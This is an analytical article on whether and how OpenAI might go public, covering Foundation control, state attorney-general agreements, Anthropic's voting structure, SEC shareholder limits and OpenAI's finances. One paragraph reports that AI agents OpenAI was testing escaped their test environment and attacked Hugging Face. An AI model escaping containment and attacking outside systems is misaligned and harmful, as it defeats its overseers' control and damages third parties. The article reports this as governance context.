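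Supporters of a listing can reply that small investors can no longer buy OpenAI at an early price, and that the alternatives to a listing are worse for them. US companies sell private shares mostly to "accredited" investors. To qualify, individuals generally need an income above $200,000 or more than $1 million in wealth, not counting their home. The individuals who put about $3 billion into OpenAI's March round were clients of three large banks, according to Axios.

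Everyone else can invest only indirectly, through a fund or company that owns OpenAI shares. Axios also reported that ARK Invest, an American fund manager, would add them to several of its exchange-traded funds, which anyone can buy. But US rules limit such funds to 15% in assets they can't readily sell, so someone who buys one to invest in OpenAI is mostly investing in other companies. Someone who buys Microsoft or SoftBank shares for that reason is also mostly investing in other businesses.

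Specialised funds can hold far more private stock, but they tend to charge for it. A fee of 2.5% a year takes about 12% of an investment over five years. Buyers may also overpay for the fund's shares. In April 2024, shares in Destiny Tech100, a listed fund with stakes in SpaceX and OpenAI, briefly traded at more than ten times the value of its holdings. Listed OpenAI shares would be cheaper to hold and much easier to price.

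A listing would also spread ownership to people who never decide to buy the shares. By mid-July 2026, about a month after its IPO, SpaceX had joined the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, so funds that track the index had to buy its shares. If OpenAI joined the index too, those funds would buy its shares at whatever price the market had set by then, and many people with retirement savings would own a little of the company.

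## The view that outside shareholders would weaken OpenAI's mission

Several nonprofit groups and former employees think that outside shareholders will pull OpenAI away from its stated mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that surpasses people at most tasks, "benefits all of humanity". Savers who came to own a little of the company through an index fund would have a different goal, because they would want its shares to rise.

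Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers, AI-safety advocates and former OpenAI staff, has made the most detailed case for this view. It began in 2025, when OpenAI planned to remove its business from nonprofit control. The campaign argued in an open letter that this control let OpenAI use market forces without being overwhelmed by them. The economist Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel prize for his work on contracts, added a statement calling the plan "dangerous".

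The campaign was mostly writing about outside investors in general, not stock-market investors in particular. Put together, its reasoning is roughly this:

1. OpenAI's founding document commits it to benefit humanity rather than "the private gain of any person". Investors buy shares for private gain. The two aims often agree, but they part when the safer choice costs money.
2. Directors of a public benefit corporation have no duty to put the mission first unless the company's charter adds one, as Not For Private Gain pointed out in a follow-up letter. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, told reporters that the new company would have "to consider the interests of both shareholders and the mission", according to Fortune.
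3. Investors' returns used to have a cap, and the nonprofit had a right to the profits above it. Now shareholders divide any outsized profit in proportion to their stakes, so they lose more when the company holds back.
4. Shareholders can sue the directors and, if enough of them agree, remove some. The people whom the mission is meant to benefit can do neither. They rely on state officials.

A listing would not create this conflict, since OpenAI already has outside shareholders, but it would add many more of them.

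The Not For Private Gain campaign also suspects that OpenAI's hopes of an IPO have already weakened its mission. OpenAI had reserved AGI for its nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded it, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it. The 2025 restructuring ended that arrangement. The campaign's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called this "a poignant loss", but conceded that nonprofit governance of AGI might be hard to reconcile with an IPO. The campaign is guessing at OpenAI's motives, but the guess is reasonable, because investors would presumably pay much less for a company that might withhold its most valuable product.

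Other critics also worry about the investors. Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), they predicted that the conflict between returns and charitable duties would end in a legal reckoning, and that ordinary investors would pay for it. The coalition asked the SEC to pause the IPO, or attach conditions to it, until OpenAI fully disclosed these risks. Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* reports that a group of state attorneys general also asked the SEC to scrutinise the offering, partly because state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" of the shares.

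Aguilar and Bracy added that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the nonprofit got a fair price in the restructuring, so a court might order OpenAI to hand over more shares. This may be overstated, because Delaware's attorney general hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the deal before deciding not to object.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI answers that outside shareholders cannot take charge, because a nonprofit controls the company. In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that a petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations rested on "serious misconceptions". Only ten days earlier, OpenAI had dropped its own plan to remove this safeguard by ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Altman said the board had changed course after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys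 general of California and Delaware.

The two attorneys general had a say because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California. In October 2025 they agreed not to block the restructuring, in return for a set of commitments. California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) give the main terms:

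- The OpenAI Foundation holds a special class of stock, Class N. As long as it does, its board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or any material assets, issue more Class N stock, or create most kinds of new shares that vote on directors.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests at all.
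- A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, observes the company's board meetings but is not a director there.

The rule on safety decisions is the best answer to the critics because it reverses the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to consider shareholders' financial interests. If the directors stopped a profitable model for safety reasons, a shareholder could not win a lawsuit by showing that they had ignored the share price, because the rule would have required them to ignore it.

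The rule has two gaps. Directors still balance the mission against returns on other matters, such as lobbying. OpenAI also has not published its definition of a "safety and security" decision. The term clearly covers a decision to release a dangerous model and clearly excludes a plan to cut a model's price, but it might or might not cover a decision to train a model faster than a competitor.

### The Foundation's stake and the vote to remove directors

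Besides its Class N stock and its original 26% stake in ordinary shares, the Foundation holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it receives them if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) valued the Foundation's shares at about $140 billion and its share rights at about $27 billion at the end of 2025.

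The Foundation's stake shrinks whenever OpenAI sells new shares to others. If the Foundation bought none in the March 2026 round, its stake fell from 26% to about 22% (26% × $730 billion ÷ $852 billion), and an IPO would reduce it again. Dilution doesn't affect the Foundation's power to appoint directors, which comes from the Class N stock.

Dilution does matter for the removal of directors. In its account of its structure, OpenAI says the Foundation can replace directors at any time, but does not mention that shareholders can also remove some of them. Not For Private Gain found the provision in the company's charter. Shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

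If every share has one vote and the Foundation opposes removing a director, the other shareholders would need about 90% of their own votes to reach two thirds of the total when the Foundation holds 26%. They would need about 86% if it held 22%, and 67% if it had sold all its ordinary shares. Even with two thirds of the vote, they could remove at most three of the company's nine directors in a year. Shareholders could therefore put pressure on directors who they thought cared too much about the mission, but the Foundation would choose any replacements.

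### Which protections would survive a listing

The California memorandum contains no clause that ends the Foundation's powers at an IPO. The table shows who could weaken each protection and who could go to court over it.

| Protection | Legal source | Who could weaken it | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation appoints all directors | Charter and state agreements | Foundation's board, by giving up its Class N stock or approving an amendment | Foundation and both attorneys general |
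| Directors consider only the mission on safety | Charter and state agreements | Company, with the Foundation's approval | Foundation and both attorneys general |
| Safety committee can block a release | State agreements and an unpublished contract between company and Foundation | Company and Foundation together | Foundation and both attorneys general |
| Directors balance profit and purpose on other matters | Delaware law | Company and its shareholders, with the Foundation's approval to change the stated purpose | Shareholders with enough stock, including the Foundation |
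| Foundation's stake | Ordinary shares | Company, by issuing shares; Foundation, by selling | Nobody, since OpenAI need not keep it at 26% |

Public shareholders could not weaken any of the first three protections by themselves, but the Foundation's board could weaken all of them. If the board gave up the Foundation's Class N stock or agreed to a change of mission, outside investors would gain influence that they could not win in a vote.

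The attorneys general are the main check on that. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material cut in its own Class N rights. An IPO alone does not require this notice. The attorneys general also have no veto, so one who objected would have to persuade a court, which for California is the Superior Court in San Francisco. But OpenAI can end the memorandum only if the other side agrees.

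Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiary is "all of humanity". These beneficiaries cannot sue on their own, so protecting the mission depends heavily on how willing the elected attorneys general of Delaware and California are to act. Aguilar and Bracy reported in July 2026 that California had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI.

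### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, was an early donor and now runs a competing AI business, sued in federal court to remove Altman and reverse OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, according to ABC News.

The outcome of Musk's lawsuit helped OpenAI's plans for a listing, because few investors would buy shares in a company that a court might soon break up. But the case was decided on Musk's delay in suing and did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. State officials can still enforce their own agreements with OpenAI.

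Critics also used evidence from the trial. The coalition EyesOnOpenAI (2026) cited text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives, Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott, and questioned whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board. It asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit his deal with OpenAI and to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before the IPO.

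David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk, found that OpenAI had made its chief executive harder to fire (summarised in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025*, 2026). Before October 2025, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could fire the chief executive. Now two thirds of the company's non-employee directors must agree. There are eight such directors, so firing Altman takes six votes, and three directors can block it. The Foundation could replace those three first, but most of its directors also sit on the company's board.

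### Whether the Foundation would use its power

Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, thinks the Foundation's legal powers hardly matter. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

There was some evidence that the nonprofit had used its power, since its board fired Altman in 2023. Public Citizen itself had described how "the for-profit forces rallied and replaced the nonprofit board" when the board tried to assert its authority. A more accurate complaint is that the nonprofit's one attempt to use its power failed.

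Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the safety committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He also said that nobody had pushed back. This is weak evidence against Weissman's view, because the public doesn't know which models were involved or how long they were delayed. A week's delay does OpenAI little harm, and as far as outsiders know, the committee has never held back a major product for months.

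But in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has said that the safety committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack. Not For Private Gain (2026) could not establish whether the committee had known of earlier containment failures, and found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help oversee the company. The committee's members are part-time. At the trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", even though the state agreements made the Foundation responsible for overseeing safety.

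Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, which OpenAI says avoids "fragmented governance". The agreements required that a second director join Kolter in serving only the Foundation within a year. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the restructuring, called this the bare minimum. It also listed business ties that could cloud directors' judgment, such as Altman's holdings of more than $2 billion in companies that did business with OpenAI.

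Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that the Foundation's right to hire and fire the shared directors is "effectively meaningless" as a protection for the mission if those directors are loyal mainly to the company. It said the right would mostly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The campaign cited a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had considered giving the nonprofit special voting powers in February 2025, when Musk was trying to take over the company.

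This helps to explain why Weissman has made two complaints that seem to conflict. One is that the nonprofit restrains nothing. The other, according to Public Citizen, is that the structure would shield OpenAI from "the basic shareholder accountability attached to publicly traded firms". He compared it to a dual-class share structure, in which insiders hold shares with extra votes. Both complaints could be right, because the Class N stock keeps outsiders from choosing the board whether or not the Foundation uses its power. If the Foundation is passive, nobody holds OpenAI's managers to account, and public shareholders could not change that.

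The Foundation has its own interest in a high share price. Nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI, and the warrant is worth something only if the shares do extremely well. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this would bias the safety committee towards releasing models quickly. OpenAI sees the link as an advantage, because the Foundation will have more to give away if the company succeeds.

A listing might help the mission by making it easier for the Foundation to diversify. EyesOnOpenAI wants it to spread its wealth across other assets, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, and that would be much easier if OpenAI's shares traded every day. Aguilar and Bracy noted that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board. It would then care less about the share price, but other shareholders would find it easier to remove directors. The best compromise is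 probably to sell only part of the stake.

### How votes work at Anthropic

Anthropic, which former OpenAI leaders founded in 2021, has gone public without giving its new shareholders much say. It began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 in the largest IPO on record, Scripps News (2026) reported. Like OpenAI, it is a public benefit corporation.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of common stock, of which Anthropic offered the public only one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, the trust's single Class T share elected four of seven directors shortly before the IPO.

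Seven founders have the deciding vote on almost everything else. Their company, Founder LLC, owns a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes, while each public share has one vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). The seven include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but not another co-founder, Ben Mann, according to Dina (2026) in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*.

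At a shareholder meeting with 1,000 votes, Founder LLC would cast 501, and all the ordinary shares together would cast the other 499, however many there are. If public investors owned a tenth of the ordinary shares, they would have about 50 votes.

- A pension fund proposes that Anthropic publish more about its safety tests. Every other ordinary shareholder agrees, but Founder LLC does not. The proposal fails by 501 to 499.
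- The founders and the board want to merge Anthropic with another company, and every ordinary shareholder objects. The merger passes by 501 to 499.
- The trust's seats on the board come up for election. The trust fills them, and the public has no votes to cast.
- Fewer than three of the founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days, which ends its special vote. The ordinary shares should then decide most questions, and the public's tenth should count as a tenth. The trust still elects most of the board.

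A public shareholder can still sell, speak at the shareholder meeting, and sue over false statements. Delaware law also generally gives a class of shares its own vote on a charter amendment that would worsen that class's rights. So holders of the public class might be able to block such an amendment, but they could not change how Anthropic runs its business.

Votes are only one source of pressure, since Anthropic's managers still have a share price to worry about. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the IPO to put more strain on the company's unusual governance. But the listing weakens the claim that public investors would insist on control, because they bought Anthropic shares that gave them almost no control.

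Anthropic's trust separates control from ownership more cleanly than OpenAI's structure does. Its trustees can't hold Anthropic stock directly, whereas the OpenAI Foundation has most of its wealth in OpenAI. But Anthropic's founders have a great deal of power, and outsiders are less able to check how the trust works. The trust agreement is not public and can be changed. No charity controls Anthropic, so state officials have no role there comparable to the one they have at OpenAI.

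OpenAI would need the Foundation's written approval to give Altman a special share that voted on directors. If the change materially reduced the Foundation's rights, the Foundation would have to notify California first.

Nobody outside OpenAI and its advisers knows whether the company plans anything like this, or what share classes it would have after an IPO, because its draft filing is confidential. The latest public guide is the charter of October 2025, which authorised 17,870,000,001 common shares and about 5.5 billion preferred shares, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. The one share above the round number is presumably the Foundation's Class N share. Preferred shares usually convert into common shares at an IPO, so OpenAI will probably have to amend the charter. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety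 committee's contract will survive. OpenAI will have to answer in its prospectus if it has not done so by then.

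## Whether US law would force OpenAI to become a reporting company

OpenAI might have to publish much of what a prospectus contains even if it never held an IPO. When Altman said the company would cross "shareholder limits", he was almost certainly referring to section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. That section requires a private company to register with the SEC, and then report like a public one, once enough people own its shares directly. Congress added it in 1964 because some companies had many shareholders but no exchange listing, and so told them very little.

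### Who counts as a holder

The text of the law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, applies to companies with total assets above $10 million on the last day of their fiscal year. Such a company must register a class of its shares if, on that day, the class has either:

- 2,000 holders of record, or
- 500 holders of record who are not accredited investors (for individuals, people below the income and wealth thresholds for buying most private shares).

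OpenAI passed the asset test years ago, so only its number of holders matters.

A holder of record is a person or entity listed in the company's own register of shareholders. The register can be much shorter than the list of people with money in the company. Under SEC rules, a fund normally counts as one holder however many investors it has. This includes a special purpose vehicle (SPV), which pools investors' money to buy shares in a single company. Brokers also generally hold clients' shares in "street name", so one record holder stands for many owners, according to *Exchange Act Registration and Reporting Triggers*, a guide by the law firm Ward and Smith.

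The count also excludes people who received their shares as pay, provided the company issued the shares under an employee compensation plan and an exemption from registration. They remain excluded after they leave the company. But anyone who buys the shares from them counts, and so does an employee who buys extra shares in a funding round.

The SEC rule in PocketLaw's *Registration of securities; exemption from section 12(g)* bases accredited status on an investor's circumstances at the end of the fiscal year, not on the day they bought. An investor who qualified on a high salary and then retired might no longer qualify.

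A company over either limit at the end of its fiscal year has 120 days to file for registration, which takes effect within 60 days of filing. If OpenAI's fiscal year follows the calendar and it is over a limit on 31 December 2026, it must file by 30 April 2027, and the registration would be in force by 29 June. Only the year-end count matters, so a company with 2,300 holders in July can avoid registering if it buys out enough of them by December. Once registered, though, a company generally has to get below 300 holders before it can end its registration.

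### A worked count

Take an invented AI company with one class of shares. On 31 December its owners, direct and indirect, look like this:

| Group | Owners | Holders counted | Counted and not accredited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and funds that invested directly | 140 | 140 | 0 |
| Wealthy individuals who invested directly | 1,000 | 1,000 | 90 |
| Clients of ten SPVs | 6,000 | 10 | 0 |
| Current staff with shares from their pay | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
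| Former staff with shares from their pay | 1,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Individuals who bought from former staff | 350 | 350 | 30 |
| Total | 13,990 | 1,500 | 120 |

Nearly 14,000 people and institutions have a stake in this company, but it is 500 holders short of the main limit and does not have to register.

Suppose it had also sold shares directly to 400 unaccredited members of the public. It would have 1,900 holders, still below 2,000, but it would have to register because 520 of them would be unaccredited. It would not have to register if all 400 buyers were accredited. If the 400 had instead invested through an eleventh SPV, they would have added only one holder, although other rules make it hard for an SPV to take money from unaccredited investors.

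The SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024) lists exclusions for people who buy through crowdfunding or Regulation A, which allows limited sales to the general public. But the crowdfunding exclusion ends once a company has more than $25 million in assets, and the Regulation A exclusion has similarly low ceilings. OpenAI is far too big for either, so a direct sale to a few hundred small investors could be enough to make it register.

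SPVs are an obvious way around the limits. Under an SEC rule, if a company knows, or has reason to know, that a form of ownership exists mainly to get around section 12(g), the investors behind it are each counted toward the limits. That purpose is hard to prove because most SPVs have other uses, such as sparing a company from dealing with hundreds of small investors.

SpaceX managed its register this way. It arranged sales of existing shares through SPVs partly to stay private, according to TBPN Digest's *Elon's Inner Circle Sells SpaceX and xAI Stakes via SPVs* (2025), which summarises a report in *The Wall Street Journal*. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended registration statement for its IPO, lists 30 entities linked to one investor, Antonio Gracias of Valor Equity Partners, that together held about 503 million shares. These entities added 30 names to the register, however many clients they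 had.

### Reporting without a listing

Section 12(g) makes a company register its shares and publish reports, but it does not make the company sell new shares, list on an exchange or accept new owners. The SEC says that a company can become a reporting company even if it has never registered a public offering. The supermarket chain Publix has filed annual and quarterly reports for decades, but it sells its shares only to its staff and directors and does not list them on an exchange.

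In Publix's position, Altman would have the reporting duties of a listed company's chief executive, and OpenAI would get no money for them.

Companies approaching Section 12(g)'s shareholder limit have usually listed, probably mainly because registering without listing requires much of the same work and disclosure. The registration document needs much the same information as a prospectus, and competitors see the accounts either way. Cooley GO's *What Is the 500 Stockholder Rule*, a law firm's explainer, notes that companies generally start reporting only when they have decided that the benefits of going public outweigh the costs. Section 12(g) can impose many of those costs on a company that has not decided this. Listing then costs comparatively little extra and brings in cash, a market price and shares that staff can sell.

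Staying unlisted may also get harder once a company reports. According to SpaceX's filing, outside investors who have held restricted shares for six months can generally resell them to the public once the company has been reporting for 90 days. Without a listing, an informal market could develop, with few trades and an erratic price. A company can prevent this if it has the right to block transfers, but its staff and early investors would be unhappy.

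### Google, Facebook and the old limit of 500

Before 2012, a company had to register its shares with the SEC once it had 500 holders of record, whether or not they were accredited investors, as the SEC noted when it proposed rules for the new limits. Employees who had received shares as pay counted toward the 500.

Google reached this limit in 2003. In a letter in its prospectus, founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin wrote that Google generated enough cash for its needs and that its investors were patient. But the law required some private companies to report as if they were public, and the founders said the deadline for doing so had accelerated their decision to list. Google filed for its IPO on 29 April 2004, 120 days after the end of its fiscal year, and its shares began trading that August.

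Facebook anticipated the 500-shareholder limit earlier. In 2008 SEC staff agreed that the company did not have to register the restricted stock units (promises of future shares) it gave employees. In January 2011 Facebook announced that it had raised $1.5 billion, including $1 billion from a fund for foreign clients of Goldman Sachs. It said it had expected to pass 500 shareholders during 2011 even without Goldman's investment, and would start publishing financial reports by 30 April 2012. It filed for an IPO on 1 February 2012 and listed in May.

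Neither company had to list its shares, since publishing reports would have been enough. Google is the better precedent for Altman's remark because it had little need for capital. But the deadline seems to have affected when Google listed more than whether it did. Page and Brin wrote that they had always assumed they would probably go public some day if things went well.

Congress relaxed the rule in the JOBS Act, which became law on 5 April 2012, six weeks before Facebook's shares began trading. The act set the present limits and excluded shares received as staff pay from the count, and the SEC later wrote the change into its own rules. Google and Facebook are therefore weaker precedents than they seem, because many of their shareholders were employees, and under today's count both might have stayed below the limits for years.

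### Proposals to loosen the limits again

A bill in Congress would raise the effective limit further by no longer counting large institutional investors towards the 2,000, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 4130*. FastDemocracy's *Small Business Relief Act* shows that the House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 28 votes to 24 on 17 December 2025 and sent it to the full House in February 2026. It lists no later step.

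The bill would not change much for a company like the hypothetical one above. It would remove the 140 companies and funds from the count, and perhaps the ten SPVs, which would lower the total from 1,500 to about 1,350. Most of the remaining holders are wealthy individuals, who would still count.

The House has also passed a much broader package, the INVEST Act, by 302 votes to 123, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Incentivizing New Ventures and Economic Strength Through Capital Formation (INVEST) Act* (2026). It then went to a Senate committee. The act would give individuals more ways to qualify as accredited, so fewer would count towards the limit of 500. Both bills lapse unless they become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

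The SEC has concentrated on easing requirements for companies that already report. It estimates that 81% of public companies would qualify for lighter disclosure under one of its May 2026 proposals, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Rulemaking Updates* (2026). Under its previous chairman, Gary Gensler, the agency planned to revise the definition of a holder of record, which might have added people who invest through SPVs to the count, but it never published a proposal.

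### How close OpenAI is

OpenAI has not published its number of holders. If it had been over either limit on 31 December 2025, it would have had to register by 30 April 2026 and would be publishing reports by now, but it publishes none. Unless the SEC has given it an exemption, which the law allows, OpenAI was probably below both limits at the end of 2025.

The count of holders on 31 December 2026 will be the first to include the March 2026 funding round, in which individual clients of three banks invested about $3 billion. The banks most likely pooled their clients' money, which would add only a few holders to OpenAI's register. If OpenAI had instead registered each client separately, and they had invested $1 million each on average, there would be 3,000 of them, enough to exceed the limit by themselves.

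OpenAI also has a great deal of control over who joins the register. It says that nobody can transfer its shares without its written consent, and that any transfer without that consent is void. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silicon Valley Faces a Reckoning Over Special Purpose Vehicles* (2026) describes how OpenAI warned in May 2026 that unauthorised sales through SPVs might be invalid, and how Anthropic issued an even stricter warning the same day. Such sales often leave the register unchanged anyway, because the buyer gets an interest in the SPV and the shares stay in the SPV's name.

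OpenAI's own investors are more likely to push up the number of shareholders. A venture fund near the end of its life may want to give its shares to its clients, which could turn one holder into a few hundred. OpenAI could refuse, or find an existing shareholder to buy the shares. It can probably keep doing this for years, though some investors will resent it.

The law gives fairly weak support to Storyboard18's description of the listing as "unavoidable". Altman may well be right that OpenAI will cross the limits at some point, but that depends mostly on how many direct owners it chooses to admit. Crossing them would mainly change OpenAI's incentives, since the law would still let it choose whether to list. It could no longer keep its accounts confidential, which is one of the main attractions of being private, and its managers might then decide, as Google's did, that they may as well list.

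## Whether private investors can keep funding OpenAI

Altman's other reason for expecting a listing was that OpenAI needs "lots of capital". The company has so far raised its share capital privately, including $122 billion in March 2026. In the autumn it tried to raise about $30 billion more, then cut the target to $20 billion, and by early December it had still not raised the full amount.

### How much OpenAI plans to spend

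When Altman recorded the podcast in December 2025, OpenAI had about $1.4 trillion of infrastructure commitments, which he had said a month earlier would run over about eight years. In February 2026 the company told investors it was aiming for about $600 billion of computing by 2030. But a presentation it prepared in July for a computing deal put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Stan warns that the July figure may cover more than the February one, so part of the increase may not be real. The latest estimate, from Ehsan (2026) in *OpenAI Is Burning $45 Billion This Year, 80% More Than It Planned*, puts OpenAI's compute commitments through 2030 at roughly $750 billion, though that figure may come from an estimate made before July.

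OpenAI has probably scaled back less than these totals suggest, because most of the drop comes from counting fewer years. Spread evenly, $1.4 trillion over eight years is $175 billion a year, and $856 billion over five years is $171 billion a year.

The plan has changed a lot since Altman spoke of "checkpoints" for adjusting it, though outsiders still don't know how much of the spending is binding.

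### Revenue, losses and cash

OpenAI expects a net cash burn of $45 billion in 2026, up from the $25 billion it forecast in February, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, so the overspending came later. Ehsan attributes it to infrastructure, a custom chip called Jalapeno, a planned consumer device and tougher competition.

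| Period | Revenue | Cash burn |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $13.1 billion | $8 billion |
| 2026 (expected) | $35 billion | $45 billion |
| 2027 (forecast) | $105 billion | $40 billion |
| 2028 to 2030 (forecast) | reaching $350 billion in 2030 | about $193 billion in total |

The 2025 revenue comes from TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, and the figures for 2026 and 2027 come from Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). The $193 billion is what remains of the $278 billion burn that OpenAI projected in July for 2026 to 2030, after subtracting the newer figures for 2026 and 2027. It is probably too low, because the July projection may not include all of this year's overspending. Even so, it means that OpenAI expects to burn an average of about $64 billion a year from 2028 to 2030, more than in the years before.

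In the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $13.5 billion, so it spent about $2.35 for every dollar of revenue. In 2025 it spent about $2.60, based on the $34 billion of spending that *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) took from audited accounts. That is a small improvement for a company whose revenue is nearly tripling. In the same quarter Anthropic had revenue of nearly $17 billion, lost $567 million and generated $2.6 billion of cash, according to *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the reporting.

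OpenAI's growth has also stalled. On 4 December, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's own expectations. The newspaper partly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, according to the summary in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI replied that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly" and that its annualized enterprise sales had doubled in the third quarter.

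Annualized revenue is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a year, and companies calculate it in different ways. OpenAI's $50 billion figure is partly a forecast. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that the company combines revenue from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year.

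If it is roughly right, OpenAI can still come close to its 2026 target, because $50 billion a year is $12.5 billion a quarter and the target requires almost $13 billion in the fourth quarter. The 2027 target is much harder. Starting from $50 billion, annualized revenue would have to grow by about 11% every month to bring in $105 billion over the year, and would reach about $175 billion by the end of it. At 5% a month, which would still be fast for most companies, revenue for the year would be about $70 billion. OpenAI would then burn up to $75 billion in 2027 instead of $40 billion, depending on how much it saved by serving fewer customers.

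OpenAI is not about to run out of money. Ehsan reported that it had more than $100 billion in cash, and a source told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. The two figures may refer to different dates or count different assets. On OpenAI's forecasts, $100 billion would last until about the end of 2028 and $130 billion until the spring of 2029. With 5% monthly growth in 2027, $100 billion would run out in the spring of 2028. A company has to raise money well before it runs out, so in that case OpenAI would need new funds in 2027.

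### From $122 billion to $11 billion

The March round raised $122 billion at a post-money valuation of $852 billion, so the new investors got about 14% of the company. Most of the money came from a few investors. If Amazon, SoftBank and Nvidia invested the amounts expected in February, everyone else together supplied about $12 billion.

The total also seems to include the $35 billion that Amazon will pay only if OpenAI meets its conditions. Without that money, the round comes to about $87 billion.

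In September, investors approached OpenAI about a new funding round at a $1.2 trillion valuation. OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion, citing its latest models and demand for its coding tool Codex, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). One person familiar with the talks said the money could let OpenAI delay its listing by one or two quarters.

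The negotiations then went steadily against OpenAI:

- Later in September, it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion.
- By 22 October, it had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion after some investors objected to the price. It still hoped for up to $30 billion, and investors from the United Arab Emirates were leading the round with the investment firm Coatue. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, reports that OpenAI pitched the round as an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO.
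- On 30 October, the deadline for commitments, some investors reduced the amounts they had planned to put in. OpenAI cut its target to $20 billion at most, of which it had secured about $11 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026).
- On 1 December, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was struggling to raise the rest and had given investors more time.

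Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, gives the fullest summary of the December report. A financial adviser said that no wealthy client had shown interest and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. The expected participants included MGX of Abu Dhabi, Coatue, SoftBank and the venture firms Sequoia Capital, Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz.

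Investors objected to the price, and some also disliked how OpenAI presented its annualized revenue. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in September the company had told investors to expect $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had indicated a month before. That would reasonably alarm an investor trying to value a company at more than a trillion dollars.

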